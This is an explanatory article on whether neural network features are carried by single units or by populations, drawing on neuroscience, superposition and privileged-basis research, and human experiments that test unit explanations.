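# Are features in neural networks carried by single units or by populations? What human tests of unit explanations show

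## What does it mean for a feature to be carried by one unit or by many?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers and produces another. Training sets the weights, the multipliers that fix how strongly each number in one list affects each number in the next, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle of the network should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what they do represent. One common method is to choose a single number, collect the images that push it highest, and describe what those images have in common. This method assumes that the network stores each property of the input in its own number. On the rival view, a property is a pattern across many numbers, and a single number means little by itself.

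### Units, directions and features

A unit is one position in the list of numbers that a layer outputs. Many researchers call it a neuron. In a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, a unit usually means a channel, which is one filter that the layer applies at every location in the image. Researchers often average the filter's results into a single number. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input.

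If a layer has 512 units, its response to an image is a list of 512 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 axes, called the activation space. A direction in this space is a set of weights, one per unit. How far an image's point lies along a direction is the sum of the unit activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A basis is a set of directions that can serve as the coordinate axes of the whole space. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, call the basis whose axes are the network's own units the native basis. There are infinitely many others, because the axes can be rotated without moving the points or changing the distances between them.

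"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions without committing firmly to any of them. The first, any function of the input, seems too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature, when it looks like a mixture of two. The second, a property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has described. The third, which they prefer, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also treats one unit per feature as the ideal case, which is awkward when that is the point in dispute. A more neutral definition is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

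Elhage and colleagues also suppose that features combine by addition. Each feature has its own direction W, and an input that contains features at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produces the activations x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The hypothesis covers only the step from features to activations. Getting from pixels to "there is a dog here" is not linear. The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points to work on features that seem to need several dimensions each, or that interact. But the hypothesis lets us state the two views exactly.

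In an axis-aligned code, or local code, each feature's direction has a single non-zero weight, so one unit carries the feature. In a population code, or distributed code, the direction has several or many non-zero weights. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) place directions on an index from 0, when all units have equal weight, to 1, when one unit has all the weight. In a layer of 100 units, a direction with equal weights on three units and none on the rest scores about 0.92, and one with equal weights on fifty scores about 0.33.

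### What "this unit detects dogs" might mean

People who call a unit a dog detector may mean any of three things. The unit may be readable, in that an observer can tell from its activation whether the image contains a dog. It may be exclusive, in that it responds only to dogs. Or the network may use it, in that later layers get their information about dogs from that unit. Writers often fail to separate these claims. For example, *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a definition of local coding by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers that requires both that one can interpret the output of a single unit and that the unit "does not directly contribute to the representation of anything else".

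Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when they say that a brain area represents faces. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate the claims with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a feature s and a neural response r they define:

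- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes;
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that the feature explains.

Sensitivity corresponds to readability. Specificity comes close to exclusivity, although noise lowers it too, not just other features. The two measures have the same numerator but different denominators, so a response can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a unit whose activation always shows whether a dog is present, but also varies with the lighting, the background and the time of day, is sensitive to dogs but not specific to them.

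Both scores depend on which features the experimenter thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the study are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Similarly, a unit that responds to fur would look like a "dog" unit if dogs were the only furry things in the images.

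A claim about use is different because it is causal. A brain area may carry information about ripeness because activity spills into it from a neighbouring area, without affecting whether the person eats the apple. The best evidence of use comes from interfering with the response and observing what follows. Pohl and colleagues' standard example is an experiment in which Salzman and co-workers stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion in area MT, a motion-sensitive part of the monkey's visual cortex. The stimulation shifted the animals' reports of what they saw towards that direction.

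### Two units, two features

A feature can stop being readable from a single unit even though the layer still holds the information. Suppose a layer has two units and its input contains two features, A and B, at strengths a and b. In the local code, A has the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1), so the activations are a and b. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees and adding a mirror flip, which together leave all distances unchanged, puts A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71), where 0.71 is short for 1/√2. Unit 1 then has the activation 0.71(a + b) and unit 2 has 0.71(a − b).

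| A present? | B present? | Local code (unit 1, unit 2) | Rotated code (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

In the rotated code nobody can tell A from B by looking at unit 1, which stands at 0.71 for either of them alone. Unit 2 stands at zero both when neither feature is there and when both are. Yet the pair of activations still identifies every case. Multiply each activation by 0.71 and add:

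0.71 × 0.71(a + b) + 0.71 × 0.71(a − b) = 0.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = a.

The same sum with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 gives b. This is a linear readout, the kind of weighted sum that units in the next layer compute anyway. If each unit has independent noise of variance v, the readout has noise of variance 0.5v + 0.5v = v, so it is no noisier than reading unit 1 in the local code.

Pohl and colleagues' measures quantify the change. Suppose each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. In the local code, unit 1 has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for feature A. In the rotated code, unit 1 takes three values with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits, of which only 0.5 bits are about A. Its sensitivity to A falls to 0.5 and its specificity to one third. Unit 2 has the same scores for A, but the two units together still have a sensitivity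 of 1.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if one applies an invertible linear map, such as a rotation, to a set of activations and applies the inverse map to the weights that follow, the network gives the same output as before for every input. This holds only if no operation acts on each unit separately between the two steps. Many layers include such an operation, and these layers may have a privileged basis, meaning axes that the network's design encourages features to line up with.

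### The same dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists were arguing about single cells and populations well before researchers began studying the units of image classifiers. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that a perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as specific as a word. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, places Barlow's "cardinal" cells in a line of similar ideas that includes William James's "pontifical" cell and Jerome Lettvin's "grandmother" cell, which would respond only to one's grandmother. Barlow's version is milder because a perception takes several active cells rather than one, though each cell still has its own meaning.

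The best-known early evidence for populations came from studies of movement. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and co-workers recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as the animals reached in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction and progressively less as the reach turned away from it. A single cell firing at half strength is therefore ambiguous, because a reach to the left of its preferred direction and one equally far to the right produce the same firing. Georgopoulos's population vector resolves this by giving each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length that increases with the cell's firing. The sum of the arrows points close to where the arm will go. As *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* summarises the case, computing the direction requires pooling the cells. Each of these neurons is still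 quite intelligible on its own, so the units in a population code can make sense individually.

*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* adds two general reasons to doubt that single neurons carry features. The same neuron responds quite differently when the same stimulus is repeated, and the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex correlates only weakly with an animal's decisions. Neither reason is decisive, because a brain with many noisy copies of each one-feature cell would show both effects, and the average over the copies would be reliable.

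*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported what looked like a grandmother cell. The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, so that doctors could locate their seizures. One cell fired to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and stayed nearly silent for most of the other eighty pictures. Another, in a different patient, responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. Of 993 recorded cells or small clusters of cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

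These cells are remarkably readable, but they are not exclusive, and their discoverers never said they were. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The Aniston cell also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. A session used only about ninety pictures. If each cell responded to just one of the many thousands of things a person can recognise, so small a search would almost never find it. The search's success therefore suggests that each cell responds to more than the experimenters saw, and the same reasoning applies to artificial units. Discover (2009) reported the group's estimate that any given image activates about 0.1% of medial temporal neurons, roughly a million cells, and that each neuron responds to perhaps a few dozen images. Quian Quiroga,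 Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe*, accordingly argued that the code is sparse, with few cells active at a time, and that one cell per concept is an unlikely reading. The 2005 recordings involved no intervention, so they do not show whether the brain uses these cells to recognise anybody.

Work on the prefrontal cortex gave another reason to look beyond single cells. Mattia Rigotti and co-workers described neurons there with mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines this as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables. The counterpart in interpretability research is a polysemantic unit, one that responds strongly to several unrelated features. The rotated units in the two-unit example mix A and B linearly, which doesn't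 change what a downstream cell can compute with a weighted sum, because any weighted sum of one pair of units has an equivalent for the other. But if a third neuron fires only when A and B occur together, its response supplies the product ab. A downstream cell can then detect "A or B but not both" with the single weighted sum a + b − 2ab, which no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b alone could do. On this account, some neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because they mix variables nonlinearly, which lets simple readouts make more distinctions.

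How much of the cortex works this way is still unsettled. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas named in its title. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex that respond only to number, some that respond only to the decision, and others that respond to both.

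Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, use "population doctrine" for the belief that the population, rather than the neuron, is the basic unit of computation. Their "state space" is an activation space with one axis per neuron, and their "coding dimensions" are directions in it. They give an example that a cell-by-cell analysis would probably have missed. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the direction of the population's activity vector indicates which object the animal sees, while the vector's length predicts how well the animal will remember it. The length depends on all the neurons, including those with no preference for the object on the screen. Ebitz and Hayden warn that finding information in a population does not show what the information is for. Many brain regions carry a decodable trace of how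 valuable an option is, but the trace may be a by-product of the choice, so populations need the causal test as much as single cells do.

### What depends on the answer

If a layer of 512 units has an axis-aligned code, 512 good descriptions cover everything it represents, but under a population code all 512 could be correct without naming a single feature. In the rotated example, the true descriptions are "rises with A and with B" and "rises with A, falls with B". Someone could solve for the two features from the exact formulas, but not from a short phrase for each of several hundred units. If the layer is in superposition, with more features than units, there are also fewer phrases than features. People usually find the phrases by looking at the images that drive a unit highest, which makes the problem worse. For unit 2, those images all contain A and lack B, so a person who sees only them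 will describe it as an A detector and never learn that B lowers its activation as much as A raises it.

The choice of methods depends on the same question. De Varda and colleagues observe that if a network's axes are arbitrary, studying individual units reveals no more than studying random directions, but if the axes are privileged, methods that ignore them miss real structure. They also caution that the existence of polysemantic units doesn't settle the question, since a unit may respond to several things and still favour some of them more than a random combination of units would. Colin and colleagues warn that having people judge one unit at a time can also distort comparisons between networks, because a network that spreads its features over more units can look less intelligible than another even if its features are clearer.

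## Why would training line features up with units, and why might it not?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same loss, even if their inner layers code features differently, so the loss cannot favour either code. Whether training would line features up with units therefore depends on how rotating a layer's axes affects the outputs.

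### What a rotation leaves unchanged

If a layer's output goes straight into another weighted sum, the next layer can undo any rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write this out for a two-layer network with nothing nonlinear between the layers, where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights, O is the rotation and O⁻¹ its reverse:

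f(x) = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

For every such network with an axis-aligned code in the middle, infinitely many others with a population code work equally well, so a researcher who found a unit that responds to dogs there would have found it by luck.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In the two-unit example, an input that contains only feature B gives the activations (0, 1) in the local code, and ReLU doesn't change them. In the rotated code, the same input gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). The readout, which returned 0 for A and 1 for B before ReLU was applied, now returns 0.5 for both. Changing the readout weights can't fix this, because an input with both features gives (1.41, 0), exactly twice the activations for B alone. Any weighted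 sum that correctly returns 0 for A when only B is present therefore also returns 0 for A when both are present.

When each unit applies a nonlinear function to its input, only a few changes of axes leave the network's output unchanged. With ReLU, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, one can reorder the units, or flip the signs of a unit's input and outgoing weights. The native basis, in which each axis is one unit, is therefore privileged, because these changes only swap its axes or rescale them.

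The symmetry argument shows only that the axes differ from other directions, not that this difference makes features align with them. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable at all, and they add that features often fail to align with such a basis.

### Rotating a trained network

A trained network might still cope with a rotation if its later layers could adapt. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's output just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the others on the same data. They repeated this for each layer in turn, retraining only the layers not yet frozen.

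Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the damage was greater in later layers. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing one layer at a time also substantially reduced accuracy.

Later layers therefore depend heavily on the axes along which a trained layer applies its nonlinearity. But this result depends on the rotated layer being frozen, because if it had been free to train, its weights could have absorbed the rotation. The experiment shows that the weights and the axes fit each other, which could happen under either a local code or a population code that relies on particular combinations of units.

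### Moving the activation function

If features line up with units because nonlinearities are applied unit by unit, applying them along other axes should make features line up with those axes instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by applying tanh along a rotated set of axes in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The middle layer had no nonlinearity before it, so a function's bounds could not by themselves make its activations cluster. Bird also chose an optimiser and starting weights that favour no axis.

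The method sweeps a cone through the plane between two axes and counts the activation vectors inside it. Before training, the counts were low. After training, they rose and fell in step with the rotated axes, and in some planes the highest and lowest counts differed by around 90% of the dataset. The same sweep along the units' own axes, or along random ones, found almost no clustering, so the clustering had followed the activation function.

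*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares ordinary tanh, which acts on each unit separately, with a replacement that has no special axes. The replacement shrinks the length of the whole activation vector to tanh of that length and keeps its direction, so it treats all directions alike. The two functions give the same result for any vector that lies along an axis. Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR images, using 18 units in the middle layer. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, and the number close to the planes between pairs of axes grew from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training. With the replacement, that number stayed near 2,000 and the activations remained spread out. A leaky version of ReLU, which also acts on each unit separately but otherwise differs from tanh in almost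 every way, gave a similar contrast.

Some of the beams lay along the axes, and others lay on the diagonals between them. In one of the five networks, all the beams were diagonal. An activation vector on a diagonal involves several units equally, so a privileged basis can organise a layer without giving each feature its own unit.

Clusters of activations are also not the same thing as features. Bird compared how some axes responded to different classes of image. One axis separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, apparently by the amount of sky or water. Another seemed to respond to eyes, and perhaps to headlights. Other axes showed no such pattern, and Bird concludes that there are some "grandmother neurons" but not enough evidence for a local code across the layer. The networks are small, and the labels are one person's reading of a few hand-picked axes. The causal result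 is better supported than the labels, because only the activation function changed within each comparison.

### More features than units

Even a strong pull towards the axes cannot give every feature its own unit if there are more features than units. Elhage and colleagues built a small artificial network to find out when training would squeeze in the extra features and when it would drop them. The input is a list of n features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

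h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the table W is feature i's direction in activation space. The transpose Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back out, and b is a list of constants. The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

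The first term falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, the amount by which one feature disturbs the readout of another, and it is zero only if their directions are at right angles. In this linear case, adding an extra feature never lowers the first term by more than it raises the second, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

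The ReLU changes that balance. Take three equally important features in two units and place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its own strength. With b at zero and every active feature at strength 1, the network gives:

| Active features | Unit 1, unit 2 | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
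|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are equally active, the network recovers each at half strength. If their strengths are unequal, say 1 and 0.4, it recovers the stronger as 0.8 and the weaker as 0. When all three are equally active, they cancel completely.

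Superposition works better when features are sparse, because they are then rarely active together. The alternative to the triangle is to give two features a unit each and ignore the third, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active. If each feature is active in one input out of ten, the average squared error is about 0.017 for the triangle and 0.1 for the alternative. If each is active in nine inputs out of ten, the error is about 2.3 for the triangle and 0.9 for the alternative, so dedicated units are better.

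When a network has fewer units than features, the features' importance determines which ones it represents. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, they represented the top four as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The changes between arrangements tended to be sudden.

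This network has no nonlinearity on its two units, so it has no privileged basis. Rotating the triangle to any angle leaves the loss unchanged. In the table, feature 1 lies along unit 1 only because that makes the arithmetic easy. No rotation could align more than one of the three features with an axis.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden units to see both pressures at once. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five units. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

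| How often each feature is active | Best code found |
|---|---|
| at least 50% of inputs | five features with one unit each |
| 20–50% | three features with their own units; three more share two units |
| 15% | two features with their own units; five more share three units |
| 12% | one feature with its own unit; six more share four units |
| 5–8% | eight features share all five units |
| at most 4% | each feature corresponds to a pair of units |

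The features stay tied to particular small sets of units throughout. In the last row, the code uses every possible pair of units, since five units make exactly ten pairs. A layer can contain both single-feature and polysemantic units, so finding a single-feature unit is poor evidence that its neighbours also carry only one feature.

Elhage and colleagues say it is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. A network trained to copy its input doesn't need the hidden ReLU, and bypasses it when possible. They went on to train networks to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and features again aligned with units. But nobody knows how sparse the features of a real image classifier are, or how many there are per unit, and the predicted code depends on both. Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition.

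### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are a harder test of the symmetry argument. Each block of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The hidden units in a block's multilayer perceptron (MLP) each apply a nonlinearity, but the residual stream has none, and blocks read from and write to it only through weighted sums. If the symmetry argument holds, the stream's individual coordinates should have no particular meaning.

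Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to twenty times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later found the same in a model with 200 million weights, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out.

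They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values push it much higher. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without a privileged basis should have a kurtosis of 3. The real stream's kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis shows that the basis is privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 would not prove that it isn't.

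Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. They considered rounding errors in computer arithmetic, but rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was 3. A transformer evidently doesn't need special coordinates in its residual stream, so the usual ones look like a side effect of training.

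That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if the axes turn, the step turns with them. Adam, which most transformer training uses, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale that weight's step. On the first step this makes all the weights move by the same amount, whatever the size of their gradients, so the direction of the step depends on the axes used to describe the weights. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Leaving aside the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's step is (1, 1). In the axes of the rotated two-unit example, the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41) and Adam's step is again (1, 1), but in the original axes that step is (1.41, 0).

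Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had done so by ruling out other explanations. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam directly with gradient descent on a model with 12 million weights that writes children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, although the model trained with gradient descent needed about sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss.

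Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a model ten times larger, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam and between 3 and 5 under gradient descent. They also wrote OrthoAdam, a variant that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages and rotates the resulting step back. With it, kurtosis fell to 3.0, and the model predicted text about as well as before. This is good evidence because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the axes in which they are taken.

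OrthoAdam removed the extreme values only when combined with a modified attention function and a normalisation step that uses a single scale for all coordinates. Kurtosis went back up to 188 with standard layer normalisation and to 323 with standard attention. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had shown that extreme values persist when a model is trained with Adam but without standard layer normalisation. Together, these results suggest that extreme values have several sources, any of which can be enough to produce them.

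An optimiser can be adaptive without favouring particular axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) contrasts Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately, with optimisers such as Shampoo, which multiply the gradient by whole matrices built from past gradients. Those matrices rotate with the axes. Adam does seem to benefit from the usual axes, however. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) report that it trains transformers less well after a random rotation of weight space, though some structured rotations do no harm. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used a restricted kind of rotation around the residual stream, which may be why their models performed no worse.

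A few coordinates with huge values don't show that each coordinate carries one feature. Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and suspect that they are meaningless artefacts. De Varda and colleagues have better evidence that the stream's axes carry some content, since they compared response patterns rather than sizes. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the native axes had almost no advantage over rotated ones before training and gained a small one, mostly late in training. They suggest that Adam may lead a coordinate to draw most of its input from a few MLP units and so take on their tuning, but they have not tested this by training with another optimiser.

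### Do different networks arrive at the same axes?

If training favours certain axes, separately trained networks might end up with matching units. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that this must happen under some conditions. The name comes from the informal principle that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways and that their solutions are more alike.

Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to reordering and rescaling. Rotated copies of a layer are always weakly aligned, so weak alignment alone is not evidence about whether features line up with units.

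Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the units that the task uses. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the response but cannot remove or create a bend. If the two networks agree up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinearity, their bends must fall in the same places, so their units must match. A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the data and the next layer gives its output some weight. If the task requires at least 400 used units in a layer of 512, then at least 400 of the 512 units, or 78%, must have a partner in the other network.

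A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two minimal networks (roughly, those without redundant units) agree at the final layer, they also agree at every earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. Similar results hold for approximate agreement, but the guarantees loosen as the errors grow. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that two assumptions need testing: that real networks are close to minimal, and that learning does not lead them to the exceptional weights.

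Brown and colleagues' measurements show why minimality matters. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, paired their units as favourably as possible, and measured how well the paired units' activations agreed. Agreement was far from perfect and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. Wide networks have many more units than a ten-class problem needs, so they are unlikely to be minimal solutions, and the exception at the narrowest widths is as the theory would lead us to expect. This single comparison doesn't confirm the theorem, though. Agreement rose considerably when the second network inherited just two frozen early blocks from the first, which suggests that much of the difference comes from arbitrary choices early in the network.

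The theory covers the MLP and attention parts of a transformer but not the residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi expect features to align only weakly with units. The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found there needs another explanation, such as the Adam optimizer.

Even where the theorems apply, they address only whether networks share axes, and networks can share axes without each axis carrying a single feature. In the toy network with ten very sparse features, the best code represents each feature with a pair of units. Two networks that both learned this code could match unit for unit, yet no unit in either would stand for a single feature.

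## How well do people predict what a single unit responds to?

The arguments about training don't establish how many units in a real image classifier make sense to people. To measure this, researchers show people an explanation of a unit, usually a set of images that activate it strongly, and ask them to predict how the unit responds to new images. These experiments test only whether people can understand a unit, not whether it responds to a single feature or whether later layers use it.

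### One trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version of the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each trial shows a participant nine reference images on the right that activate a particular unit strongly and nine on the left that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, the query images. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. The participant also rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns whether the choice was right.

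Borowski and colleagues told people without a technical background that the images on the right were a computer program's "favorite images", and asked them which query image would also be a favorite. Participants can do this task without saying what the unit responds to or knowing what a unit is.

The weak images are the ones with the lowest activations in the whole dataset. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, so these values can be far below zero. Showing both extremes lets people notice what lowers a unit's activation, as feature B does for unit 2 in the two-unit example. It also lets them find the answer either by spotting what the strong references share in one query image, or by spotting what the weak references share in the other and ruling that image out.

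The references can be natural exemplars, which are photographs from a dataset, or feature visualizations, which are synthetic. To make a feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The argument for synthetic images is that they should contain only what drives the unit, while photographs contain other things too. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, its exemplars will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the sky matter.

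Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest version of the task, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, they ranked the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes, and took the 200 at each end of the ranking, enough for 20 trials. At each end, they used the 180 most extreme as references and the other 20 as query images, so both query images in a trial came from the outermost 0.02% of the dataset.

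The interpretability score is the share of trials that people get right. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose people know the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guess in the rest. Their score is then

k + (1 − k)/2,

and a score of 80% means that they knew the answer in 60% of the trials. Scores for single units are also noisy. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 30 responses per unit, and people who only guessed would get 20 or more of 30 right about one time in twenty. Averages over dozens of units are much more reliable.

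### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested GoogLeNet (Inception V1), a 2014 convolutional network that interpretability researchers have studied more than most. They made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how much the explanations help.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units from nine parts of the network. They were right in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and 82% with feature visualizations. They also answered almost four seconds faster with exemplars and were more confident. Without references they were close to chance, so the query images alone provided little information about the answer.

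The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and 80 units. It also varied how many references people saw.

| References | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 73% | 64% |

The margins of error (two standard errors) are between 2 and 5 points. The result for exemplars was almost the same in both experiments, while the result for visualizations was ten points lower in the second. The two experiments used different people and mostly different units, which may explain the drop. Experts did no better than lay participants, so the task doesn't seem to require technical knowledge.

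Published feature visualizations are often hand-picked, so they may show units that are much easier to interpret than typical ones. In the first experiment, nine of the 45 units were ones that looked especially interpretable, and people did slightly better on them than on random units. The difference was significant only when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two kinds of reference.

Exemplars have an advantage because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because people want to understand how a network treats natural images. The synthetic images also activate units about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, well outside the range of normal inputs. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early, at the photographs' activation level, the images showed almost nothing recognisable.

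Some units were easy to predict from either visualizations or exemplars. Their reference images tended to show clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs at one extreme and people at the other. Units were harder when their references had little in common, or shared only something small such as an eye. The difficulty could also depend on the kind of reference. For one of the hardest units, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with visualizations, but nine did with exemplars. For another unit, visualizations worked better. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how they had done it.

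### Covering part of the image

Someone could match bird photographs to other bird photographs without knowing whether a unit responds to feathers or to beaks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a stricter test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what drives a unit should be able to predict how its response changes when part of the image is hidden.

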